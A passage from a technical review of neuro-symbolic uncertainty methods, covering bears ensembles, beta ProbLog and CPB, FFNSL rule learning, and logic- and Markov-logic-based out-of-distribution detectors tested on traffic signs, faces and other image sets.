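| Single network | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Bears | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The single network correctly predicted at least 90% of the familiar sums, but only about 43% of the digits and almost none of the new sums. Its labels were well calibrated on familiar sums, so a user could not have told from its answers that it was misreading digits. Bears roughly halved the calibration error for digits to 0.37, which is still large, with slightly worse results for familiar labels. It was also uncertain about every digit except 0, although 0 + 1 = 1 should determine the 1 as well if the network reads each image separately.

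Marconato and colleagues also ran tests on dashcam images, where the system had to choose safe actions. DeepProbLog had a macro-F1 score of 72% for the actions and 34% for the concepts behind them. Bears reduced the calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58 for the concepts overall, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for those that determine whether to stop or go.

People can use the uncertainty from bears to choose which concepts to label, though bears doesn't correct the concepts itself. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling the 50 objects with the highest uncertainty under bears raised concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy reached about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by a single network's uncertainty.

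An ensemble of five to ten networks was enough in these experiments, but each network adds training time, and covering every valid reading could in theory take as many networks as there are readings. The uncertainty that bears measures also differs from vacuity, because a few digit labels would reduce it but more sums of the same kind wouldn't. The new sums contained only familiar digits, so the results don't show whether the networks would also disagree about a letter.

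## Passing uncertain outputs through a rule base: beta ProbLog and FFNSL

An operator can use a network's vacuity to spot a doubtful conclusion only if the rules carry the uncertainty about each fact through to that conclusion. Two other projects from the DAIS programme keep the rules outside the network and give them uncertain inputs. Beta ProbLog applies hand-written rules and gives its answers with a margin of error. FFNSL learns rules from images that a network has labelled, and gives less weight to doubtful labels.

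### Two facts and one rule

ProbLog, the logic language behind DeepProbCEP, normally attaches one probability to each fact. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) attaches a beta distribution instead. This is a Dirichlet distribution with two classes, "true" and "false", and with a flat prior its parameters are the counts of true and false observations, plus one each. A fact that was true in all eight observations gets Beta(9,1), and a fact with no observations gets Beta(1,1).

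Suppose someone writes the rule "alert if A and B", where A and B are independent. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each fact's probability, the alert has

mean = μ_A × μ_B

variance = σ_A² μ_B² + σ_B² μ_A² + σ_A² σ_B²

If A follows Beta(9,1), its mean is 0.9 and its variance 0.008. If B follows Beta(1,1), its mean is 0.5 and its variance 0.083, so the alert has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. If B follows Beta(50,50) instead, as it would after 49 true and 49 false observations, the mean is still 0.45 but the standard deviation is about 0.06. Ordinary ProbLog would return 0.45 in both cases, although a few more observations of B could change the answer a lot in the first case and would change it little in the second.

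The product of two beta distributions usually isn't a beta distribution, so the method replaces it with the beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. The formula given earlier for ensembles yields the sum of the new distribution's parameters, and its vacuity is 2 divided by that sum. The method raises the sum where necessary to keep both parameters at 1 or more.

| A | B | Alert: mean | Alert: standard deviation | Substituted distribution | Vacuity |
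| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(9,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.45 | 0.27 | Beta(1.1, 1.4) | 0.79 |
| Beta(9,1) | Beta(50,50) | 0.45 | 0.06 | Beta(26.9, 32.9) | 0.03 |
| Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.25 | 0.22 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.50 |

### How a long rule hides ignorance

In the last row, there is no evidence about either fact, yet the vacuity of the alert is only 0.50. With ten unobserved facts joined by "and", the alert would have a mean of 0.001 and a vacuity of 0.002. The low mean follows from the assumptions, because ten independent facts that are each as likely to be false as true will rarely all be true. But a vacuity that low normally reflects about a thousand observations, and here there were none. Readers of the conclusion therefore also need to see the vacuity of the facts behind it.

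A similar error can occur when a network with many classes supplies the facts. If a ten-class evidential network has no evidence about a sound, each class's probability follows Beta(1,9). Under beta ProbLog's default prior (weight 2, base rate 0.5), this becomes a disbelief of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.2. A designer can restore the vacuity to 1 by setting the prior weight to 10 and the base rate to 0.1.

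Intervals preserve ignorance better. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) extends the theory behind ProbLog so that rules can use mass functions, which give each fact an interval from its belief to its plausibility. When a rule joins independent facts with "and", their beliefs multiply, and so do their plausibilities. Beta(9,1) corresponds to an interval from 0.8 to 1, and Beta(1,1) to one from 0 to 1. The first alert in the table therefore has an interval from 0 to 1, and the second has one from 0.39 to 0.51. A rule that joins ten unobserved facts, or any other number, also gives an interval from 0 to 1.

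Azzolini and colleagues consider a drone that looks for broken-down vehicles. Its vision network may recognise a "passenger vehicle" without recognising the make, and a mass function can assign belief to the whole group. However, an interval as wide as 0 to 1 accurately represents complete uncertainty but doesn't help in deciding which of two alerts to investigate first.

### Facts that depend on one another

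Beta ProbLog computes "or" by splitting the possibilities into branches that can't occur together, then adding their means and variances. Adding variances is correct only if the branches are independent, but they often share a fact. Suppose A follows Beta(90,10), B follows Beta(1,1), and the branches are "A and B" and "A and not B". Together these are equivalent to A, so the result should be Beta(90,10). The means correctly add up to 0.9, but the variances add up to 0.136, which is impossible because a probability with a mean of 0.9 can't have a variance above 0.09. The safeguard then produces Beta(9,1), as if there had been eight observations of A instead of 98.

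Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) removed the independence assumption in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*. Their method, CPB, records the covariance between the steps of the calculation, a measure of how much they vary together. It works on probabilistic circuits in general, including those that ProbLog builds from rules.

In their worked example, a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and a neighbour, John, calls if he hears it. The probability of a burglary follows Beta(2,18), that of an earthquake Beta(2,8), and that of John hearing the alarm Beta(3.5,1.5). Once John has called, the probability of a burglary has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.23. John's hearing affects whether he calls, but not what set off the alarm. The 2018 formula still adds the uncertainty about his hearing to the answer, while the covariances in CPB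 cancel it out.

CPB also makes approximations. For products, it leaves out the last term of the variance formula, so two unobserved facts joined by "and" get a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.22.

### Testing the margin of error

The experiments tested whether the margins of error are right when there are few observations. Neither paper used a neural network or unfamiliar inputs. In one program, stress and the influence of friends cause people to smoke, and smoking can cause asthma. Cerutti and colleagues drew true probabilities at random, simulated 10, 50 or 100 observations, and asked who smokes and who has asthma. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the actual errors with the errors the beta distributions predicted. All the errors below are root mean squares, which give more weight to large mistakes.

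| Observations | Actual error, both beta methods | Predicted by the 2018 method | Predicted by CPB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.036 |

Tracking dependence made the margins of error nearly correct but didn't make the estimates more accurate. The 2018 method overstated its error by a third with 10 observations and by a factor of two with 100. Subjective logic's standard operators were less accurate and slightly overconfident. With 100 observations, their predicted error was 0.049 and their actual error was 0.052. Random sampling also gave good margins of error, but it needed more than 200 samples per question to estimate the amount of uncertainty almost as accurately as CPB.

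In the 2018 tests on Bayesian networks, beta ProbLog mostly matched the best specialised methods. It did worse on a network in which one variable depends on three others, with an error of 0.070 compared with 0.055 after 50 observations. Cerutti and colleagues attributed this to rounding in their program.

These margins are meaningful because the parameters come from counted observations. An evidential network's parameters are not guaranteed to have that basis. The earlier targets of (10, 2) and (901, 101) differed only because of the training setting λ, but they would enter a rule with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.01, and beta ProbLog would carry either one through to the conclusion.

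### FFNSL: confidence as the price of ignoring an example

FFNSL, short for Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner, does use networks, and it learns its rules. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, describe the following procedure:

1. A pretrained network gives each image in an example its most probable symbol, such as "jack of hearts".
2. The lowest confidence among those images becomes the confidence of the whole example. Multiplying it by 100, rounding down and adding 1 gives the example's penalty.
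3. A logic learner searches for the set of rules with the lowest score, which is the length of the rules plus the penalties of all the examples that they fail to explain.

In the main test, four players each play a card, and the highest card in player 1's suit wins. One example shows the 10 of hearts, jack of hearts, 4 of clubs and 8 of spades, with the label "player 2 wins". If the network's confidences are 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty is 81. Rules that fail to explain this example must offset that penalty with reductions of at least 81 elsewhere. An example with a penalty of 3 barely justifies adding one condition to the rules.

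The penalty uses only the confidence in the top symbol, so a card with a lot of evidence split between two symbols can receive the same penalty as a card with very little evidence, even though their vacuities differ.

People can also supply background knowledge. For the card game, Cunnington and colleagues wrote down the suits, the order of the ranks and when one player's card outranks another's. They also restricted the search to combinations of 96 possible rules. From 104 tricks, FFNSL learned that a player wins unless their suit differs from player 1's or someone has a higher card in player 1's suit.

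The second task was to decide whether a partly filled Sudoku grid is valid, given images of handwritten digits. FFNSL learned from 320 grids that a grid is invalid if a digit appears twice in the same row, column or block. The background knowledge specified which cells belong to each row, column and block.

A random forest (a collection of decision trees) and several neural networks needed a hundred times as many examples as FFNSL to approach its accuracy on the card game and 4-by-4 Sudoku. Part of FFNSL's advantage came from the hand-written knowledge it was given. These other methods failed completely on 9-by-9 Sudoku, but the random forest did about as well as FFNSL when its input also included whether matching digits shared a row, column or block.

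### Other decks and rotated digits

To test how well FFNSL works when its neural network mislabels images, Cunnington and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training examples with altered ones. For the card game, they used two decks with different artwork, Batman Joker and Captain America, and harder versions with other playing cards in the background. For Sudoku, they rotated the digits by 90 degrees. The label of each example stayed correct. These changes are all covariate shift, because they alter how a card or digit looks but not which card or digit it is.

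On the Captain America deck, an ordinary softmax network identified only 7% of the cards correctly, yet 96% of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.95. EDL-GEN, an evidential network that trains on outliers it generates itself, had similarly low accuracy, but only 10% of its answers were that confident.

The choice of network mattered little for most of the range. With either network, FFNSL learned much better rules than its rivals until about 90% of the card examples were altered. Above 90%, its accuracy on the two plain decks stayed between about 70% and 100%, while that of rivals with the same amount of data fell to about 40%. The rules were tested on the true symbols, so these figures don't include mistakes in reading the test cards. On the hardest deck, FFNSL's accuracy also fell to about 40% when nearly every example was altered.

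### Better labels or better confidence?

EDL-GEN could help by labelling more altered images correctly or by giving its wrong labels lower confidence. To separate these effects, Cunnington and colleagues also ran FFNSL with a penalty of 10 for every example, so that confidence had no effect. They repeated each test 50 times at the highest shares of altered examples, which were 95% to 100% for cards, 80% to 96% for 4-by-4 Sudoku and 95% to 99% for 9-by-9.

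| Altered images | Network with the more accurate rules | Did EDL-GEN's confidence help? | Did softmax's confidence help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batman Joker | EDL-GEN | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Batman Joker, other cards behind | EDL-GEN | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Captain America | EDL-GEN | Yes | No clear difference |
| Captain America, other cards behind | EDL-GEN | Yes | No clear difference |
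| Rotated digits, 4-by-4 | EDL-GEN | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated digits, 9-by-9 | No clear difference | Yes | Yes |

With the Batman Joker deck, EDL-GEN's advantage came from its labels, which contradicted the winner in fewer tricks, and its confidence scores added little. With softmax, nearly every card had high confidence, so the penalties were almost equal.

The result was the reverse for 4-by-4 Sudoku. EDL-GEN read more rotated digits correctly than softmax but produced more grids that contradicted their labels, and with equal penalties it led to worse rules. Weighting the penalties by its confidence scores more than made up for this. In the card game, the benefit of confidence shrank as the share of altered examples approached 100%, because few correct examples were left to favour.

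In the hardest card test, another cause was how the networks' mistakes were distributed. EDL-GEN led to slightly more contradictory tricks than softmax, and equal penalties removed any effect of confidence. Yet with 95% of the examples altered, FFNSL learned the rule about higher cards in 72% of runs with EDL-GEN and only 24% with softmax. The softmax network labelled nearly 60% of all cards as kings, so the true winner was labelled with the highest card in only 9% of the tricks, compared with 19% for EDL-GEN. Mistakes spread over many ranks did less damage than the same mistake made repeatedly, and neither accuracy nor confidence measures that difference.

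Cunnington and colleagues also tested photos of crops with altered colours. EDL-GEN identified 31.8% of these correctly, much more than softmax, and led to better rules. Its confidence scores made the rules shorter but hardly more accurate. On unaltered crops, EDL-GEN's confidence was too low. It was right 83% of the time, but 58% of its answers had a confidence below 0.25.

### Confidence stops at the learned rules

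Confidence affects which rules FFNSL learns, but not how it applies them. For a new trick, the network passes only its top symbol for each card to the rules, which treat it as certain. When the test images were altered too, the whole system's accuracy on the card game fell roughly in line with the accuracy of the card labels. When more than 80% of the cards in the harder Batman Joker test were altered, FFNSL did worse than rival methods that mostly answered "player 1", who won 38.6% of the tricks.

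A small loss of accuracy on ordinary images can also outweigh better confidence estimates. EDL-GEN classified 98.6% of unrotated digits correctly, and softmax 99.3%. If errors were independent, the chance of classifying every digit correctly in a 9-by-9 grid with 30 filled cells would be about 66% with EDL-GEN and 80% with softmax. FFNSL was therefore more accurate with softmax on 9-by-9 test grids, especially when few of them were rotated.

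### Inputs that fit no symbol

None of these experiments included an image with no correct symbol. Suppose player 2 puts down a train ticket. The card network has 52 outputs, and FFNSL takes the highest even if all are equal. During learning, such a choice does little harm, because a confidence of 1/52 gives a penalty of only 2. Once the rules are in use, FFNSL treats the ticket as one of the 52 cards, and player 2 may win if that card is the king of hearts.

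Passing on the full uncertainty doesn't entirely solve this. Even if an evidential network has no evidence about the ticket, its 52 class probabilities must sum to 1, so a rule that applies to every card, such as "the object is red or black", would have a probability of 1 with no uncertainty. Azzolini and colleagues' intervals have the same problem, because belief in the full list of classes is always 1.

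For the crop task, the network had an extra output for unrelated background images, and FFNSL created no training example when the network predicted background. This helps with known unknowns, but it depends on the network classifying the image as background, which is hardest for kinds of image missing from its training data.

Withholding the symbol can be worse than guessing it. In FFNSL's learned rules, a player wins unless the system can prove that someone beat them or that they played the wrong suit. If the network outputs no card for player 2, the system can prove neither, so player 2 counts as a winner. To handle the ticket safely, the rule base would need a symbol for "unknown card" and a rule that withholds the result when that symbol appears.

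## Checking inputs against written knowledge: logic-based detectors

A system can also use rules to withhold a result when facts about an input contradict one another. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) uses rules to check whether the label a network has chosen fits the image's other properties, and rejects the image if it doesn't. Because the rules only check the label, a misfiring rule can cause a needless rejection but can't make the system confident about an unfamiliar object. The rule "eight sides means stop" did that with the octagonal wall clock because it was used to choose the label.

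### A priority road sign of the wrong colour

Traffic signs suit this approach because regulations fix their shapes and colours. Kirchheim and colleagues used GTSRB, a collection of photos of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Three ordinary softmax networks predict the sign's class, colour and shape, respectively. A logic program then compares the three predictions with hand-written rules such as "if stop sign, then red and octagonal". Of the 1,720 possible combinations of class, colour and shape, the rules allow only 43.

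In one example, the system received an image from outside the sign collection. The class network classified it as "priority road" with 100% confidence, while the other two networks classified it as a red square. Priority road signs are yellow squares, so this combination broke a rule and the system rejected the image. A person can see the reason for the rejection, much as FERL can identify the attributes that look unusual.

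The rules also catch some misclassifications of familiar inputs. The class network labelled a partly hidden real sign "keep right" with 96% confidence, but the other networks correctly predicted a yellow square. Keep-right signs are blue circles, so the rules rejected the image. This prevented an error, but it counts as a false alarm in a test of OOD detection because the sign was familiar.

If an image breaks no rule, the system scores it by averaging the three networks' highest softmax probabilities. Kirchheim and colleagues also tested this "ensemble" without the rules, so the difference between the middle two AUROC columns below comes from the rules.

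| Familiar data | Rules alone | Ensemble | Ensemble with rules | Best feature-based detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 86.1% | 99.77% | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Primates | 73.9% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Fruit | 74.6% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

On traffic signs, the detector left little room for improvement even without the rules. When both versions were set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, adding the rules reduced the false alarm rate from 0.99% to 0.60%.

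For primates, the rules made detection worse. Kirchheim and colleagues took the rules from WordNet, a database of concepts, which records, for example, that every gibbon is a lesser ape. The system needed eight networks, and a mistake by any of them could cause a contradiction. If each were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 8% of familiar images. The class network alone actually mislabelled 18.6% of the familiar primates, and it had mislabelled 46.8% of the familiar images that the system rejected.

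Adding a rule can never cause the system to accept a combination it previously rejected. As the rule base grows, the system therefore rejects more combinations, and eventually it rejects too many to be usable.

### Giving each rule a weight

Kirchheim and colleagues suggested adding probabilities because strict rules ignore the networks' uncertainty about the concepts. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, followed this up with weighted rules. Each concept network still passes on only its top answer, so the probabilities concern the rules and not the networks' doubts. For a combination z of detected concepts, a Markov logic network gives

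P(z) = exp(w₁φ₁(z) + … + wₙφₙ(z)) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, φᵢ(z) is 1 if z satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities of all combinations sum to one. Z is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Kirchheim and Ortmeier leave it out and use the outlier score

D(x) = −(w₁φ₁(z) + … + wₙφₙ(z))

When a combination breaks a rule with a positive weight, its outlier score rises by that weight and its probability falls. The stop sign rule had a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it makes a combination about 133 times less probable.

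Kirchheim and Ortmeier fit the weights to familiar images, choosing those that make the observed combinations most probable. In effect, a weight compares how often familiar images satisfy a rule with how often random combinations would. Take the rule "if not male, then no beard", which three of the four combinations of "male" and "beard" satisfy. If it were the only rule and a share f of familiar images satisfied it, the best weight would be

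w = log( f / (3(1 − f)) )

The best weight is 3.5 if 99% of familiar images satisfy the rule, 0 if 75% do, and −0.7 if 60% do. A negative weight means that breaking the rule makes an image look more familiar. If no familiar image broke the rule, the best weight would be infinite, which would make it a hard rule. Kirchheim and Ortmeier stop the fitting early, after ten rounds, which keeps the weight finite.

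### Multiplying the two scores

The rule score doesn't measure how unusual an image is to the network, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier combine it with an existing detector. They convert that detector's score into p, the estimated share of familiar images that would score at least as high. The value of p is about 0.5 for a typical familiar image and close to zero for a very unusual image. They then multiply D(x) by p.

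Suppose a network labels four images "stop sign". The rule base has a shape rule with a weight of 4 and a colour rule with a weight of 2. An image with a higher score, which here means one closer to zero, is more suspicious.

| Detected properties | Rule score | Combined score, p = 0.5 | Combined score, p = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red octagon | −6 | −3 | −0.12 |
| Blue octagon | −4 | −2 | −0.08 |
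| Red triangle | −2 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A broken rule or an unusual appearance raises the combined score. But if negative weights make the rule score positive, multiplying it by a small p makes an unusual-looking image seem more familiar. A single broken rule also matters less in a large rule base. An image that breaks one of 43 equally weighted rules keeps 42/43 of its rule score, a change of about 2%. Some of the gains on traffic signs are hard to explain with so small a change, so the fitted weights were probably far from equal.

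Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested eight existing detectors on traffic signs and on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 labelled photos of celebrities. The unfamiliar images were scenes, objects, nature photographs and random noise. The rules raised the average AUROC of all eight detectors on both datasets. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Existing detector | Signs, alone | Signs, with rules | Faces, alone | Faces, with rules |
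| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 99.0% | 99.6% | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Energy | 99.1% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 73.9% |
| Similarity to class centre | 84.1% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

The weakest detectors improved most, which makes the method look better than it is. On faces, the rules alone had an AUROC of 84.1%, and five of the eight detectors scored lower than that even when combined with the rules, because multiplying the rules' fairly good score by a poor detector score made it worse. On signs, the rules alone reached 86.2%, and every combination did better.

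Weighting the rules made little difference for signs. The strict rules alone also scored 86.2%, because each sign class has one rule. An image with a single predicted class can break only the rule for that class, so the weights only change the ranking among images that break a rule.

Checking 43 rules added several milliseconds per batch of images. For batches of more than 128 images, the neural networks took most of the time. Running a separate network for each concept takes more computation than checking the rules.

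### Rules learned from faces

No regulation says what a face must look like, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier had a program search for rules. It considered 702 candidates built from 14 attributes, and kept a rule only if it raised the AUROC on validation data by at least one percentage point. This required examples of unfamiliar images, for which they used pictures of textures. The search found five rules:

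- The person is young.
- If the person wears heavy make-up, they have grey hair.
- If the person wears lipstick, they have grey hair.
- If the person wears lipstick, they have no beard.
- If the person is not male, they have no beard.

The two rules about grey hair are wrong as descriptions of celebrities. They can still be useful if their fitted weights are negative, because breaking them would then count as evidence that a face is familiar. Kirchheim and Ortmeier note that weights can be negative but don't report the weights of these two rules.

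Strict logic cannot compensate for bad rules in this way. Adding strict rules to the ensemble reduced its AUROC on faces from 83.4% to 54.5%. Strict rules can lower AUROC only by rejecting familiar images, so they must have rejected at least 29% of the real faces. The strict version seems to have used the same five rules, in which case it would have rejected every face with lipstick and no grey hair. The comparison shows that weights can make bad rules usable, but it is weaker evidence of how strict logic would perform with sensible rules.

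With no minimum improvement required, the search kept 40 rules and overfitted the validation data. Rules found with most collections of unfamiliar images also helped to detect the other collections, but rules found with Gaussian noise made detection worse than using no rules. In their traffic sign experiments, Kirchheim and Ortmeier tried leaving rules out. With only a few rules, the detector did little better than guessing. Its performance rose steadily as they added more, and the stop sign rule made an especially large difference. Neither paper tested what happens when an expert writes a false rule.

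### Unfamiliar images that break no rule

In the 2024 experiments, one network labelled an unfamiliar image "keep left" with 96% confidence, though the image wasn't a traffic sign. The other networks reported a blue circle, a shape and colour that Kirchheim and colleagues found reasonable. Keep-left signs are also blue circles, so the rules worked as written and the image broke none of them.

The AUROC of the strict rules alone indicates how common this is. For a detector that answers only yes or no, AUROC is

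½ × (1 + share of unfamiliar images rejected − share of familiar images rejected)

An AUROC of 86.1% therefore means that the rules' rejection rate was 72 percentage points higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. If the rules rarely rejected real signs, nearly 28% of the unfamiliar images broke no rule. Only 43 of the 1,720 combinations are valid, so a random combination would pass 2.5% of the time. The networks' predictions apparently tended to agree even on images that had nothing to do with traffic signs.

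Kirchheim and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding a fourth network, trained on outliers to recognise whether an image contains a traffic sign, and a rule that every image must contain one. This raised the AUROC of the rules alone from 86.1% to 99.9%. Most of that result comes from training on outliers, because the rule only passes on the new network's answer. This form of outlier exposure conveniently leaves the original classifier unchanged, but the "keep left" image passed this check too.

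More rules could cover more cases, but Fang and colleagues' impossibility result still applies. A rule base reflects its author's assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, and an input that nobody anticipated may differ in some other way.

### Does the colour network recognise colour?

Kirchheim and Ortmeier motivate their method with the example of a blue stop sign, which most people would consider out of place. But neither paper tested altered signs, and there is reason to doubt that the rules would catch one.

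The colour and shape labels came from each sign's class rather than from looking at each photo, since every stop sign is supposed to be red and octagonal. This saves a lot of work, but it means the training data contain no sign whose colour label differs from what its class implies. A network can therefore get every stop sign's colour label right by recognising the word STOP and answering "red". It might also answer "red" for a blue stop sign, and the image would pass the check.

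Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give another example of this problem. If wings always appear against a blue background, a network may use the background as evidence for "wings", even when it has labels for the concept. To check concept networks that feed a separate classifier, they propose training several such systems independently and then swapping their concept networks. On 200 bird species with fully labelled attributes, swapping lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On artificial shapes, where they reduced the weight of the concept labels in training, the systems classified almost perfectly before the swap but only at chance level after it. The test detects concept encodings that work only with a network's own classifier, but it would miss a shortcut that all the networks share, such as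 reading colour from the word STOP.

Separate networks don't guarantee independent answers, but sharing one network worked much worse. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier put the class, colour and shape outputs on a shared encoder, the AUROC of the weighted rules alone fell from 86.2% to 53.6%. They had expected a drop, because shared features should lead to correlated mistakes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the three outputs evidently contradicted each other on familiar images as well. Adding strict rules to the shared ensemble reduced AUROC from 99.1% to 57.0%, so the rules must have rejected at least 42% of the real signs.

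Poor image quality can also change the detected concepts, so a rule base that relies on them could reject a stop sign because of fog. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, using images with ten kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog. At the most severe level, the highest-ranked concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photos on average, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the entropy of the concept scores barely changed, so a monitor based only on entropy would have detected nothing.

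Zhang and colleagues found that some concepts are much more stable than others. Retraining the final classifier on the most stable ones improved accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 on bird images. People who write rules could favour properties that stay stable in bad weather, though nobody in these studies tested that.

When a network activates the wrong concept for an unfamiliar image, the mistake can expose the image by breaking a rule or hide it by completing a valid combination. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether the concepts that a network activated fitted the image, and found that they fitted unfamiliar images less well than familiar ones.

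### Violations nobody has photographed

A rule such as "if there is a baby, an adult is watching it" is harder to check than the colour of a sign, because it depends on how people in a scene relate to each other. A network could learn to judge the whole rule, but the training data may contain no violations. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat et al., 2026) constructs the missing examples from features instead of images. For example, the method might combine the features for "there is a baby" from one video with those for "an adult is watching" from another video in which no adult is watching. This combination logically breaks the rule, so it can serve as a labelled violation.

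The table gives AUROCs for detecting real violations. The comparison method computes each rule's probability from the probabilities of its concepts, treating the concepts as independent.

| Data | Independent concepts | Trained without mixtures | Trained with mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVRER (simulated collisions) | 75.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Open Images (photos) | 82.1% | 50.0% | 89.9% |
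| VidOR (videos of people and objects) | 49.0% | 50.0% | 72.4% |

Without the mixtures, the network learned to predict that every rule holds. The comparison method already scored 99.95% on simple rules about the shapes and colours of still objects, so the new method is more useful for relations and events than for properties such as a stop sign's colour.

All the test violations came from the same collections as the training data, so these figures measure how well the method detects broken rules, not unfamiliar inputs. A video can break a rule even when everything in it is familiar. Ascárate and colleagues also supply the rules in advance and need labels for the concepts. They warn that a rule will either have no effect or always be broken if the vocabulary lacks the concepts it needs.

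CoOD, a related method introduced in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), uses descriptions of object parts instead of written rules. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the handle and body of a basket. CoOD then checks how well the parts of an image match those descriptions, and whether their arrangement resembles that in familiar photos. On generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible place, its AUROC was 94.2%, while most existing detectors scored between 40% and 60%. Its advantage was smaller on real photos of classes with similar parts in different arrangements, where it scored 75.4% and the best existing detector scored 70.0%.

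CoOD also performed almost as well with flawed knowledge. When the language model had to include at least one rare or spurious part for each class, AUROC on 54 ImageNet classes fell by 0.1 percentage points. But the full method processed 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for a simple detector that uses the same kind of network.

### Vacuity as the neural score

Neither the 2024 detector nor the 2025 one used an evidential score. Vacuity would fit easily into the 2025 formula, but none of these studies has tested this.

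The designer would replace the class network's softmax with an evidential output and measure vacuity on familiar images kept out of training. Suppose 2% of those images have a vacuity of 0.6 or more. A new image with a vacuity of 0.6 then has a p of 0.02. If it satisfies both stop sign rules in the earlier example, its combined score is −6 × 0.02 = −0.12. A typical stop sign scores −3, so this image is far more suspicious. The calculation uses only the ranking of vacuities, so it avoids Shen and colleagues' objection that the amount of evidence depends on a training setting.

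Each score could detect some unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. A red octagonal wall clock labelled "stop sign" breaks no rule, but it might receive little evidence. The image labelled "priority road" could receive ample evidence and still break the colour rule. Both scores would miss an image that receives ample evidence and a valid combination of concepts, and the evidential network's mixed record as a detector suggests that such images would be common.

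Evidential outputs could also improve the concept networks. If snow hides the edge of a stop sign, an evidential shape network could output high vacuity, and the system could alert a person that the shape is unreadable instead of reporting a contradiction. To test these ideas, researchers would need to compare vacuity, the rules and the two combined on the same images, including altered signs, such as blue stop signs, held out of training and tuning.
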